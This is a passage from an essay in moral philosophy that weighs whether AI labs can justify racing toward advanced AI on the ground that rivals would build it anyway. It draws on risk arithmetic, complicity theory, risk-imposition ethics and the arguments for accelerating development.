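The no-difference version works only if the remaining labs replace all of the risk that the lab removes by stopping. In the five-lab example, the other four must each increase their risk from 2% to about 2.5% to keep the joint risk at 9.6%. If they each increase it only to 2.3%, the joint risk falls to 8.9%, and they cancel about three-fifths of the benefit of stopping. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, the lab that stopped has still saved about 7,200 lives in expectation.

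The safer-hands version is just as sensitive to what the rivals do. A lab with a 1% risk that displaces a 2% rival lowers the joint risk from 9.6% to 8.7%. If its presence also makes the other four labs hurry, raising each one's risk from 2% to 2.3%, the joint risk rises to 9.8%, which is higher than if the careful lab had never existed. Adding a quarter of a percentage point to each rival's risk is enough to cancel the benefit.

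A safer lab may also not displace anyone. If a lab that runs a 1% risk joins five labs that each run a 2% risk, and all five stay, the joint risk rises from 9.6% to 10.5%. The newcomer needs about an even chance of driving out one of the others to avoid raising the expected joint risk.

Labs founded in reaction to other labs, on the reasoning of "better us than them", seem so far to have mostly added to the competition rather than replaced the existing labs. In May 2015, Sam Altman told Elon Musk in an email, later released in litigation, that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They founded OpenAI with several others that December. In 2021, a group who had left OpenAI, partly because of disagreements about safety, founded Anthropic. Musk, who had by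 then left OpenAI's board, founded xAI as a competitor in 2023. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all kept competing. This doesn't prove that any of the newcomers made things worse.

A newcomer could still lower the total risk by changing how the others behave. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the large grant-maker Open Philanthropy before joining Anthropic, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in July 2025 that a competitive lab can do this in three ways. It can develop safety measures cheap enough for other labs to copy, put pressure on competitors by attracting recruits with its responsible conduct, and use its access to powerful models to tell the world what they can do. In the example, the 1% lab that joins five others would have to lower their risks from 2% to about 1.8% each to offset the risk it adds. That could well happen if the measures are cheap and the other labs copy them.

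It is easy to exaggerate how much a safer developer reduces the risk by joining the race. In a dispute about Anthropic on the forum LessWrong, one participant imagined an employee who puts the chance of doom at 15% if Anthropic builds human-level AI and at 30% if some other company does. Another participant replied that one also has to consider how likely Anthropic is to be first, and whether the other companies would then refrain from building it. Suppose Anthropic has a one-in-five chance of being first. Then its presence reduces the risk from 30% to 27%, rather than halving it, and only if the others do no further damage after losing and Anthropic has not made the race any faster.

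### How close the rivals are

The first premise of each version is a claim about what other labs would do, and we can test part of it. If the leading lab were years ahead of the rest, its managers could not plausibly say that someone else was about to build the same thing.

The leading AI developers are not years ahead of their competitors. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one index of AI capability and tracks which model has the highest score. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the lead for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen models then led between February 2024 and June 2026, each for less than 100 days and for a median of about seven weeks.

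These figures overstate how often one company overtakes another, because they count each new leading model, even when the same company made the previous one. Of the five models that led in succession between September 2024 and early August 2025, OpenAI made four and Google one, so the lead moved between companies only twice. Epoch AI also counts any improvement as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error. According to the news site ProPakistani, Claude Fable 5 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by a single point in June 2026, giving Anthropic its first lead since June 2024. In early 2026, an Anthropic manager could truthfully have said both that the lead changed every couple of months and that Anthropic had not held it for a year and a half.

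Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a little further behind. Epoch AI found that from January to late May 2026 the best of them trailed the best closed models by four months on average, compared with three months in an earlier analysis of January 2023 to October 2025. The four-month figure is lenient because it counts an open model as having caught up once the older leader is no longer significantly better. The lag is six months if the open model has to score higher outright. The average gap in scores was 8 points. Another Epoch AI analysis found that the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, so 8 points is nearly seven months of progress.

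The true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public tests. The leading companies also don't always release their best systems. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models, open and closed, have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months.

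So a lab that stopped alone probably could not delay the frontier for long if its rivals kept going at their usual speed. That is a big assumption, and the index can't show whether it is true. A lab that is four months behind may be that close because the leader has already shown which methods work, in which case it would slow down if the leader stopped.

Some participants in the LessWrong dispute thought AI development was like this. One pointed to OpenAI's o1, a model released in 2024 that reasons at length before it answers, and argued that many researchers had been tinkering with the idea but everyone else invested heavily only after OpenAI demonstrated it. The same participant guessed that if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all stopped, human-level AI might arrive five to ten years later. Karnofsky thinks progress would slow only slightly if everyone who considers AI extremely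 dangerous stayed away from AI companies. The two are imagining different people leaving, but even allowing for that, they disagree about how much followers depend on leaders. I know of no measurement of catch-up times that could settle the disagreement.

A small gap between rivals' models also doesn't show what the rivals want. A company whose models are seven weeks behind might be racing because it enjoys winning or because it fears losing. Wiblin suggested to Karnofsky that if one of the top five companies dropped out, the others might feel less pressure to cut corners. Karnofsky doubted it and expected them to be delighted, since they would have a better chance of winning and an easier time recruiting.

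A company that gave up a business worth billions because it feared causing human extinction might also frighten governments, the public and its competitors' employees, or people might laugh and carry on. Karnofsky has called predicting the reaction an inherently difficult political judgement, and said that in uncertain cases the likely reaction would matter a great deal to his decision about whether to pause. If so, a lab's managers have to estimate how governments and the public would respond to its departure, as well as the effect on its rivals' engineers.

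### Carlsmith's conditional defence

People who work on AI and think it could be catastrophic need the replaceability argument most. Those who think AI is fairly safe have little need of it, since they can point to the benefits.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is one of them. In November 2025, he left Open Philanthropy to help Anthropic decide what character and principles Claude should have. At the time, he put the probability that this technology destroys humanity's entire future in double digits. He thought no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone alive. He also thought nobody, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for safely building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

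Carlsmith concluded that the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence do not currently justify the risk of developing it. The only viable justification he could see was the possibility that someone else would develop it anyway. But he thought some arguments of this form were bad, such as "Other people will build it anyway, and I want to be part of the action."

If only the prospect of others building superintelligence could justify trying to build it, then the attempt is unjustified once the others have stopped. Carlsmith therefore supports a global halt, if someone can design a good one, until people understand far better how to build superintelligence safely. He doesn't think it follows that Anthropic should shut down on its own. He expects Anthropic to do more good than harm, though he is less sure of this than he would like to be.

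Carlsmith reaches this view partly because the AI industry looks worse to him when he imagines it without Anthropic. He points out that this comparison also requires imagining what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. If its safety researchers would have done equally good work at universities or for governments, their work is not a benefit of having Anthropic. He is also wary of any case for Anthropic that depends on it doing the right thing at crippling commercial cost. That is a serious limitation, since stopping when the danger becomes too great would carry that cost.

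### George the chemist

Moral philosophers were debating replaceability long before AI labs existed. In 1973 Bernard Williams described George, a chemist with a new doctorate who can't find work. George is in poor health and has small children, and his wife's job is straining the family. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. When George objects to such weapons, the older man replies that the research will continue whether or not he takes the post, and that if he refuses, the post will go to someone without scruples who will pursue the research with more zeal.

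The older chemist combines the two versions of the argument, saying that the laboratory will carry on regardless and that George would be a safer choice for the job than someone else. Someone who judges actions only by their results has to conclude that George should take the job, and that the decision is easy. Williams disagreed. He thought that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, as opposed to what we could have prevented others from doing, and that a person loses his integrity if he has to drop his deepest commitments whenever someone else's plans make it useful.

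Williams accepted that results sometimes matter. In a companion story, a traveller called Jim comes across soldiers who are about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to release nineteen if Jim shoots one himself. Williams thought that Jim probably should, though he denied that this was obvious. Jim has three things in his favour that a lab does not: he knows what will happen if he refuses, the villagers are begging him to accept, and his shot doesn't encourage anyone to round up more villagers.

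George's case is also simpler than a lab's, because there is only one post, and if he takes it, the zealous chemist can't. No rule limits the number of companies that may develop AI, so a lab that joins the race does not keep anyone else out by joining. An employee who fills a vacancy at an existing lab is closer to George's position, but whether that employee shares the blame for what the lab does depends on more than replaceability.

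One might also doubt that Williams's worry about integrity applies to a company, which has no conscience to betray. His other point still seems to apply. A lab that builds a dangerous system has itself built it, even if a rival would have built one too.

### A slightly kinder camp guard

A harsher version of the same objection appears in the recent dispute over AI labs. In *What Deontological Bars?*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) describes a worry among people who want to pause AI research that supporting even the most careful company violates a "deontological bar", a rule that may not be broken for the sake of good results. He mentions a Twitter poll that asked whether people would become concentration camp guards if they expected to get away with being only 90% as brutal as the average guard. The prisoners would be better off, but most people would presumably still feel that taking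 the job is forbidden.

Alexander tries to work out what such a rule could be, starting with the old test of asking what would happen if everyone acted as you propose to. This explains why nobody should assassinate elected leaders. But it also seems to imply that Ukraine should abolish its army, because there would be no more wars if every country did so. It would be a disaster for Ukraine to do this alone.

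He then considers a rule against being the first to break a norm that generally works. This lets Ukraine keep its army, but it would also let Alexander mislead his readers for a good cause, since plenty of other people already spread misinformation online. He settles on a rule in between, which forbids doing what would be bad if everyone did it, unless the norm has broken down so that your enemy would take advantage of your cooperation.

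By this standard, Alexander finds no objection to supporting an AI company. Tens of thousands of people already work for such companies, investors have put in hundreds of billions of dollars, and supporting the most careful lab would not betray anyone who is holding back. But he notices that the same reasoning would allow someone to take the job as a slightly less brutal guard. To refuse that job, he thinks, one has to act as though everyone would follow the rule while knowing that they won't. This brings back the problem about Ukraine, which he leaves unresolved.

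I think Ukraine is a poor model for a lab, because Ukraine's army protects the people who would suffer if the country disarmed. A lab that drops out mainly loses its own position, while the people it endangers by staying in are mostly bystanders. *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* draws a similar contrast with nuclear weapons. A country wants them so that an armed adversary can't wipe it out, and once both sides have them, neither wants to use them, whereas companies have commercial reasons to keep advancing AI. A lab could answer that bystanders would also suffer if it left the race to more reckless companies. If so, the comparison with Ukraine is much better, but the lab is then relying on the safer-hands version of the argument and has to show that its participation lowers the risk.

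*Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, a reply to Alexander on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a bar of this kind applies only to people who believe the company is likely to cause great harm. Oddly, an executive who thinks talk of extinction is nonsense then breaks no bar, while someone who joins the same company because she takes the danger seriously may break one. The reply recommends telling the executive that he is mistaken about the danger instead of accusing him of breaking a rule. That seems a fair way to apply the rule, though he may still be to blame for not finding out about the danger.

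The LessWrong dispute was about much the same issue. One side argued that if several people are planning to murder Bob, this doesn't permit you to try to murder him in a way that is slightly less likely to succeed. The other side replied that a surgeon may operate on a patient who would otherwise die, even though the operation might kill him. The first side answered that the surgeon needs the patient's consent.

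The surgeon is the better comparison because nobody at a lab is trying to kill anyone, but labs have not asked for the consent of the people their work affects. A surgeon may sometimes treat an unconscious patient without consent, but only when the patient can't be asked and nobody has objected. The public can be asked, and some people have already objected to what the labs are doing.

### When every lab cites the others

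If the no-difference version works for one lab, it seems to work for all five, since each can truthfully say that the other four would carry on. Then no lab does wrong, even though together they impose a 9.6% risk of catastrophe that all of them might prefer to avoid. Worse, the argument can be self-fulfilling. If each lab carries on because it expects the others to, its conduct gives the others evidence for the same excuse.

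Not every lab can correctly use the safer-hands version of the argument. If all five labs claim to be the safest, at least four are wrong, and each has an obvious interest in not noticing if it is one of them. This is a reason for someone other than the lab to check the claim, but it doesn't show that every lab's claim is false.

Karnofsky accepts that "what if everyone did that?" is the right question to ask about something like littering, where the world would be better off if everyone who thinks as you do also behaved as you do. He told Wiblin that AI is different because too many of those involved don't believe in the risks or don't care about them, so they don't want to slow down and would race whatever anyone else did. He compared the situation to meeting tigers in the wilderness, where someone who tries to kill the tigers that are trying to kill him isn't betraying them.

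Carlsmith gives a more technical version of the reply. According to some theories of decision-making, you should choose as if you were deciding for everyone whose reasoning is suitably similar to yours, even if you can't affect what they do. Two people who reason in exactly the same way will make the same choice, so each has reason to make the choice that is best if both make it. This doesn't necessarily direct a lab to stop, because it covers only those whose choices would vary with the lab's own. If a company intends to continue regardless, the lab's stopping gives it no reason to expect that company to stop. Carlsmith mentions that a lab could instead follow the policy that such companies would adopt if they had wiser views, but he finds this less natural.

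I think they are right that a lab need not pretend its rivals are better than they are. But the existence of some determined racers doesn't show that stopping would achieve nothing. Suppose that three of the five labs would race no matter what and that the other two reason alike. If those two stop and nothing else changes, the joint risk falls from 9.6% to 5.9%. To cancel that reduction, each of the remaining three would have to increase its risk from 2% to about 3.3%. Karnofsky claims something similar when he predicts that determined racers would take up the investment and much of the talent. But he also expects some slowdown, so he doesn't rely on the claim that stopping would make no difference. He thinks that a small delay would be good but that the loss of a careful lab would outweigh it.

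Karnofsky also made his claim about what the other companies want while working for one of their competitors. He had joined Anthropic earlier that year, and his wife is its president. He may well be right, and he knows the people involved better than most of his critics do. But a lab can test the claim by promising to slow down if the others do and seeing how they respond. If it hasn't made that offer, it has weak grounds for insisting that they would have refused.

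### What the argument can and cannot excuse

If a lab really does lower the total risk, this argument is a good answer to anyone who says the world would be safer without the lab, and it is probably the best defence a lab has. For the defence to hold, the lab would need to have counted its effect on the speed of the race, allowed for its own bias, and compared itself with what would actually happen in its absence, not with the most reckless company it can think of.

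The no-difference version gives much less protection, even where its first premise is true. A thief who steals a bicycle a minute before another thief would have taken it leaves the owner no worse off than she would have been, but he still has to give it back. Samin doubts that most people would be any more forgiving of a company that said other companies were already putting everyone's lives at risk. Public anger doesn't settle a moral question, but in this case it probably reflects the fact that people care who did a thing as well as whether it would have happened anyway.

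Replaceability also concerns whether a lab takes part in the race, and has little bearing on how it behaves once there. That a rival would build a similar model does not explain why this lab skipped a safety test or kept quiet about a bad result. Such lapses are worse for a lab that claims to be safer than its rivals, because its care was the reason it gave for taking part. That reason can also stop applying. Carlsmith thinks there may come a time when Anthropic should drop out, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

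Finally, anyone who relies on the argument has to want others to be stopped from building the technology too. One participant in the LessWrong dispute said that if Anthropic's people believe they are building something with a double-digit chance of killing everyone, and are doing so only because others would anyway, they should say so openly and ask the government to stop everyone, including them. A lab can reasonably object that a particular law is badly drafted or would bind only the careful companies. But if it opposes any rule that would restrain its rivals along with itself, it can no longer use them to justify continuing.

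## Blame for taking part and for imposing risk

Replaceability is a good excuse only if blame depends on the difference a party makes, and some philosophers deny that it does. They hold that a party can deserve blame for taking part in what a group did, or for exposing other people to danger, even if the result would have been the same without that party.

### The airmen over Dresden

The best-known account of blame for taking part comes from *Complicity* (2000), by the philosopher Christopher Kutz. His main example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which about 8,000 airmen took part. Kutz considers the raids inhumane and militarily worthless. The city would still have burned if any one airman had stayed behind, so each could tell a survivor that he had not caused her suffering.

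Kutz thinks that each airman is accountable anyway. In *Complicitous Accountability* (Kutz, 2010), he argues that the airmen carried out the firebombing together, so it can be ascribed to each of them. Under his complicity principle, people who intentionally take part in a wrong are accountable for it, whatever difference they make. Someone who was at home in Iowa that night does not have the same connection to the firestorm. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* suggests that an airman owes things like regret, self-scrutiny and perhaps support for peace with Germany. Being accountable in this way doesn't mean that every airman deserves prison.

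The example is a weaker objection than it seems to the usual condition that people are responsible only for harms they helped cause. Dresden would have burned without any one crew, but each crew may still have helped burn it, just as each vote helps elect a candidate who wins 11–0. A better test would be an airman who took part in the raid but caused no harm because his bombs all fell into a river. He probably has something to regret, but it is much less obvious that he shares responsibility for the deaths.

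Kutz's principle also fits rival AI labs badly, because it requires each participant to intend to do his part in something the group does. The airmen intended this, but each lab wants to win, and most would be glad if the others gave up. Rivals can share an aim, as two football teams do when they meet for a match, but labs don't generally intend there to be a race. The principle would apply if several labs lobbied together against a safety law, and it applies fairly naturally inside a single lab, where the staff share a project.

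Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, widens the principle to cover people who knowingly participate in a collective harm, whether or not they succeed in contributing to it. This version applies to the race case, since a lab can know what it and its rivals are doing together without sharing their goals. It mostly doesn't apply to the delegation case, because a hospital that automates its waiting list may not know that it is taking part in a collective harm.

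Lawson's version makes it hard to decide who counts as a participant, though. The air force had a list of the crews that flew to Dresden, but nobody has a list of who is in the AI race. A company that trains small models to forecast the weather presumably isn't in it. The obvious way to decide is to ask whether the company's work adds to the danger, which is again a question about causation. Knowing participation may make a contributor's conduct worse, but it probably can't replace contribution altogether.

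### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky, who doubts that every collective harm has a sharp trigger, keeps a looser connection with results. She thinks an act can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. In *The Problem of Collective Impact* (Nefsky, 2016), she gives the example of someone who votes for Hillary Clinton to keep Donald Trump out of the White House. The voter probably doesn't expect her ballot to decide the election, but she still thinks it makes some small progress towards the result, and Nefsky thinks she is right.

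A person can contribute to an outcome without helping to bring it about. Fanciullo, in *What Is the Point of Helping?*, retells Nefsky's case of a driver who adds money to a parking meter that is already paid until six o'clock, when parking becomes free. A police officer later sees time on the meter and doesn't give her a ticket. The extra money is part of the reason she escapes one, but it was superfluous because she was never going to get a ticket for paying too little. Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, describes passengers who bail out a sinking ship with buckets. If infallible pumps would have started in time to save the ship, the bailing may cause it to stay afloat, but it does not help in Nefsky's sense.

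Her definition, as Fanciullo quotes it, applies to acts that could be part of what causes an outcome. Roughly, such an act could help to bring the outcome about if and only if, when the person acts, the outcome might still fail to occur at least partly because too few people do the same.

This makes the no-difference excuse harder to use in the earlier example, where inspectors can watch two racing labs but not three. A lab can call its racing superfluous only if at least three of its rivals are certain, not just likely, to race, because only then is the disaster already guaranteed. If enough rivals might still hold back, the lab's racing could help cause the disaster, and stopping could help prevent it.

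Similarly, an employer who keeps a person reading job applications could help preserve people's ability to challenge automated decisions, as long as it remains open whether they will lose it. Nefsky argues that the resulting obligation is imperfect, meaning that people must act in the relevant way enough of the time, but not on every occasion. She therefore agrees with Sinnott-Armstrong that a particular Sunday drive need not be wrong, but holds that someone who drives everywhere all the time may fail in her duty. Likewise, an employer could automate its payroll queries without failing in its duty, but not every decision it makes about people.

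This leniency doesn't apply to a lab. Nefsky's obligation is imperfect because each act helps without making a difference. In the five-lab example, a lab does make a difference, of nearly 2 percentage points, and it can't make up for a reckless training run in March by being careful in April.

Fanciullo gives reasons to doubt the account, starting from Parfit's case of 10,000 people who each have a pint of water to pour into a cart for 10,000 wounded, intensely thirsty people in a desert. One pint gives each wounded person an extra drop, which nobody will notice. Nefsky thinks you should pour yours in because it could help. But suppose a machine holds the other 9,999 pints and will release either all of them or none. Your pint now seems pointless, although it is as uncertain as before whether there will be enough water.

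Nefsky could answer that her definition is about acts, and machines don't act. Fanciullo then imagines 9,999 separate machines, each as likely to release its pint as one of the people was. It would be odd if you had a good reason to add your pint alongside people but no reason to add it alongside machines. Similarly, in the delegation case, a software company might switch on automated screening for all its customers by default, so that many employers "adopt" it without deciding anything. Whether a hospital has reason to keep a human in charge presumably doesn't depend on how many of the other employers made a decision.

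Asker argues that Nefsky's account fails the standards Nefsky uses to reject competing accounts. The account is supposed to give people a reason that a little inconvenience can't outweigh, and to do so in the full range of cases people worry about. Asker argues that it can't meet both requirements. So even if the account is right that the hospital has some reason to hold back, that reason may be weak, and ignoring a weak reason doesn't deserve much blame.

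### The taxi at the drawbridge

A lab could also wrong people directly by putting them in danger. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, asks the reader to imagine riding in a taxi with two close relatives when a bridge ahead starts to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would say no. The jump would save the four people a total of 20 minutes and cause 0.04 expected deaths, or about one death for every eight hours saved.

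If the driver jumps without asking and lands safely, he has still done something wrong. He is to blame for risk imposition, which means exposing others to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, makes the same point about an engineer who lets a heavy transport cross a bridge that has a 50% chance of collapsing. Even if the bridge holds, hardly anyone would conclude that she made the right decision.

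Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then about to release the model GPT-5. OpenAI released it that month and no catastrophe followed. On this view, whether the release was acceptable still depends on how large the risk was, given what people could tell at the time.

Häggström lists three differences between the cases: nobody can reliably estimate the risk from a new AI model, the stakes are vastly greater with AI, and the driver at least asks his passengers. He thinks all three give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has. He seems right about the first and third, but greater stakes mean that the possible benefits are greater too. A good AI model could be worth far more than five minutes, and the larger the benefit, the less we can learn from the driver example.

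It is also hard to say how much risk is too much. Häggström would not object to a 1 in 10^30 chance of global disaster, since crossing a street probably carries a larger chance of starting a chain of events that ends in one. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. He takes that number very seriously, but he is wary of multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses and doesn't treat the result as decisive.

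The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed that people name the highest probability of extinction they would accept in exchange for continued AI development, which he calls their "Faust parameter". He puts his own at 2%, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström declines to name his, but he judges the current risk to be well above 10% and thinks developers should have to show that it is small.

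A limit like Aaronson's applies to AI development as a whole, so the labs would have to share it. If five labs each impose a 2% risk of extinction, the joint risk is 9.6%. If every new model is allowed a 2% risk, extinction becomes more likely than not after 35 models. A lab that wants to show that its risk is acceptable therefore has to consider the risk everyone else is adding, even though it is individually responsible for the danger to which it exposes people.

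### When exposing people to risk is permissible

Hansson thinks everyone has a prima facie right, meaning a right that holds unless something overrides it, not to be exposed to risk through the actions of others. If nothing could override it, nobody could drive. So he looks for a rule that says when exposure is allowed, and tries out five:

1. The benefits outweigh the risk, whoever receives them. This would let a factory endanger its neighbours as long as people elsewhere gained enough.
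2. The benefits to the exposed person outweigh the risk to her. This would ban nearly all traffic, since a pedestrian gains nothing from most of the cars that pass her.
3. As in the second rule, or else several people are exposed to the same risk under a system that benefits her overall. You may endanger me with your car if I may endanger you with mine.
4. The risk is part of a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. This allows more complicated exchanges, in which I live near the factory that makes your medicine and you live near the one that makes my paint.
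5. As in the fourth rule, but the system must also be equitable.

He settles on the fifth because the fourth would allow a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is barely better off than it would be outside society.

The delegation case might pass this test. A bank that automates its loans exposes applicants to some risk of an unfair refusal, but those applicants may get faster medical appointments and cheaper insurance from other firms that automate. But the exchange has to be fair, and it won't be if every system keeps refusing the same people.

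The race case looks much worse. Drivers endanger one another, whereas almost nobody can expose a lab to a comparable risk in return. A catastrophe that killed everyone would harm a farmer in Malawi as much as the lab's investors, but the investors would receive far more of the profits. A lab could reply that everybody would share in new medicines. That might make the system equitable, but somebody would have to make sure the medicines reached the farmer, and a lab that leaves this to chance can't claim credit for it in advance.

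The safer-hands version of the replaceability argument helps a lab more here than the no-difference version. If a lab lowers the total risk, each person it endangers is safer because of it, which might satisfy even Hansson's second rule. A lab whose presence changes nothing has no benefit to weigh against the risk it imposes.

Asking people for their consent would help too, and the taxi driver in Häggström's example does ask. But requiring everyone's consent would give everyone a veto. Hansson points out that you could stop me from driving through your town and I could stop you from heating your house with coal. Häggström accepts this and asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He thinks we have nothing like this today. Even a perfect election would only cover the country that held it, and a lab in California may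 endanger people in Malawi. Users who accept a lab's terms of service can't consent for anyone else either, just as the taxi's passengers can't consent for somebody in a boat under the bridge.

### The case for going faster

Suppose one of the passengers is having a heart attack and the hospital is on the other side of the canal. Arriving five minutes sooner might now save her life, so a 1% risk of a crash might be worth taking.

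Defenders of faster AI development think the world is in a similar position. Roughly 60 million people die every year, or about 0.75% of the population. If advanced AI would eventually prevent nearly all such deaths, a one-year delay would lead to about as many expected deaths among people alive today as a 0.75% risk of extinction. On these assumptions, someone who cares only about people alive today should accept an extra half a percentage point of extinction risk to get the technology a year earlier. People who want to slow down would then also be imposing a risk on others, who could die before the technology arrives.

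One defender of acceleration added in an online exchange that the benefits to people now alive are fairly clear, while arguments for delay based on the next million years are speculative. Since nobody knows much about what will make the distant future better, it seemed reasonable to this person to give more weight to visible benefits. The defender considered the arguments about whether speed is best for the whole future of sentient life inconclusive, and supported acceleration on condition that developers take adequate safety measures. Another participant asked who had given labs the right to risk eight billion lives. The defender replied that causing harm is not clearly worse than allowing it, so letting people die of disease also needs a justification.

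This is a serious argument, and it doesn't require anyone to be indifferent to extinction. Häggström himself considers appeals to future generations unnecessary, because a catastrophe would also kill the people alive now.

The argument is weakest on what a delay would achieve. By the same arithmetic, waiting three years saves more of the people alive today than hurrying does only if safety research in that time cuts the risk of extinction by more than 2.25 percentage points. A cut from 10% to 7% would be enough, but a cut from 10% to 9% would not. Carlsmith, who puts the danger in double digits, thinks a delay of at least a few years would probably be better even for people who care only about themselves. A defender of acceleration who thinks the risk is 1% to begin with will disagree, because no delay could remove more than one point.

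The argument also adds up everybody's interests as if they belonged to one person. A seventy-five-year-old with cancer has a lot to gain from a cure next year and relatively few years to lose, while a healthy child can wait and has most of her life at stake. A gamble that is good on average may be bad for the child, and Hansson rejects the first of his rules for this reason. He also notes that the usual defence of going by averages relies on repetition. If seat belts are expected to save 100 lives a year, they will actually save about that many, because chance evens out over many accidents. This defence doesn't apply to extinction, which can happen only once.

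Finally, a stranger isn't entitled to bet your money, even when the odds are favourable. The argument from present lives may be a good reason for a government to support faster AI after a public debate, but it is a weaker reason for five companies to decide the matter on their own.

### People who work at the labs

If a lab does wrong by racing, its employees may be complicit. One critic tells every software engineer who asks never to work at a lab. The critic argues that labs mainly produce research that brings dangerous machines closer, and that most of their safety work either makes their products more useful or provides an excuse for building bigger ones. For example, training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers began partly as safety research but made the chatbots much easier to sell.

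In *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, Remmelt Ellen takes a similar view of that research at such labs. He adds that looking serious about safety helps a lab to recruit idealistic researchers and win over politicians. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, replied that a job at a lab, even one outside safety, can be the best next step for some of its readers.

Carlsmith thinks the effect of his own work matters more to his decision to work at Anthropic than the company's overall effect, and that the decision doesn't have to depend on whether the company does more good than harm. He accepts that, as a first approximation, an employee strengthens whatever the company is doing, so a job at a harmful company usually does harm, but he thinks particular jobs can be exceptions. He knows people working on safety inside institutions that he considers much more likely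 than Anthropic to be harmful, and thinks they are right to be there. He admits that he relies on intuition in judging their work permissible as well as useful.

The critics deny that many safety jobs at labs are better than the labs themselves, but they don't really dispute that a job can be better than the company that offers it. So the disagreement is mostly about what these jobs achieve, which may vary from job to job.

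Lepora and Goodin (2017), in *On complicity and compromise*, offer a way to compare jobs. They define complicity as a secondary contribution, actual or potential, to a wrong that someone else commits. People who fully cooperate in a wrong are principals rather than accomplices, and each bears full responsibility. A chief executive who orders a reckless training run is a principal, and the senior staff who plan it with her may be too. An accomplice need not share the principals' aims. As *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce* explains, people are complicit if they contribute voluntarily while knowing, or culpably failing to know, that they are contributing and that what they contribute to is wrong.

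How much blame an accomplice deserves depends on four factors, which *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* sets out as a formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility covers how voluntary the act was and what the person knew. Badness is how serious the principal wrong is. Contribution depends on such things as how central, close and reversible the person's part was. Shared purpose depends on how far she wants what the wrongdoer wants. A bank teller who hands over money at gunpoint scores zero for responsibility, so she deserves no blame, however much the robber takes.

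Suppose a lab is acting wrongly by racing. One employee designs training methods that make its next model more capable, and wants the lab to win. Another tests models for dangerous behaviour and thinks the lab should slow down. With invented scores between 0 and 1, the formula gives:

| | Capabilities researcher | Safety researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Badness | 0.8 | 0.8 |
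| Contribution | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Shared purpose | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Blame | 0.90 | 0.18 |

The safety researcher scores higher for responsibility because studying the danger is her job, so she can't claim she didn't know about it. Her overall blame is still much lower than her colleague's because she contributes less to the race and doesn't share its aim. If the critics are right that her work mainly helps the lab sell its models and reassure the public, her contribution might be 0.4 instead of 0.1. Her blame would then rise to 0.42, still less than half of her colleague's.

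The formula is only a rough guide. Badness doesn't affect its second term, so sharing the aims of a petty swindler adds as much blame as sharing those of a mass murderer. The formula also has no term for harm prevented. If the safety researcher's tests stop a dangerous release, that may be an excellent reason for her to take the job, but it doesn't affect her score.

The scores apply to what people do and want, not to their job titles. *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* proposes instead that a person can be complicit because her professional role depends on the principles that make up the organisation. That would count against the safety researcher too, if her role exists mainly so that the lab can keep racing. Her role can also change after she accepts it. Ellen warns that managers can tell staff to do research they never signed up for, and that those who refuse may lose their jobs. Pay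 matters too, because an employee who holds shares in the lab has a financial reason to share its aims. Carlsmith acknowledged this conflict of interest but decided to accept shares in Anthropic for now, and said he would leave if he came to think joining had been a mistake.

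## Ignorance and competitive pressure as excuses

A lab that adds to a shared danger may still say that it didn't know about the danger, or that competition left it no choice. These excuses are hard to combine, because a manager who says that rivals forced the lab to take a terrible risk admits that she knew the risk was terrible.

### Not knowing and not asking

Suppose a drug company sells a pill that turns out to damage the liver. The company has a good excuse if it ran every test that doctors then thought sensible and the damage shows up only after twenty years. If its managers skipped the liver test because they feared the result, they are culpably ignorant, meaning they are to blame for not knowing. They are usually to blame for the harm as well. How much blame they deserve depends on how much the test would have cost, how bad the harm could have been and how much reason they had to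 suspect it.

The company might instead have run the test, listened to toxicologists who warned against the pill, and decided they were wrong. Its excuse would then be disagreement rather than ignorance, and would hold only if the disagreement was reasonable.

A lab should allow for the chance that experts who are afraid of AI are right, even if it doesn't defer to all of them. Suppose a manager thinks that her lab's next model has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a group of well-informed researchers says 10%. If she gives the researchers even a one-in-ten chance of being right, the risk she should act on is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 10%, or about 1.1%, which is about eleven times her own estimate. She could justify acting on a figure close to 0.1% only if she were almost certain that the researchers were wrong.

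### What the labs have said about the danger

In May 2023, the lab heads Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war.

On 26 January 2026, Amodei published an essay that Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, called a warning about AI's imminent risks. According to Quartz, he wrote that humanity would soon have "almost unimaginable power" and that it was deeply unclear whether its institutions were mature enough to use it. On 12 September he urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", and Altman and Elon Musk backed him.

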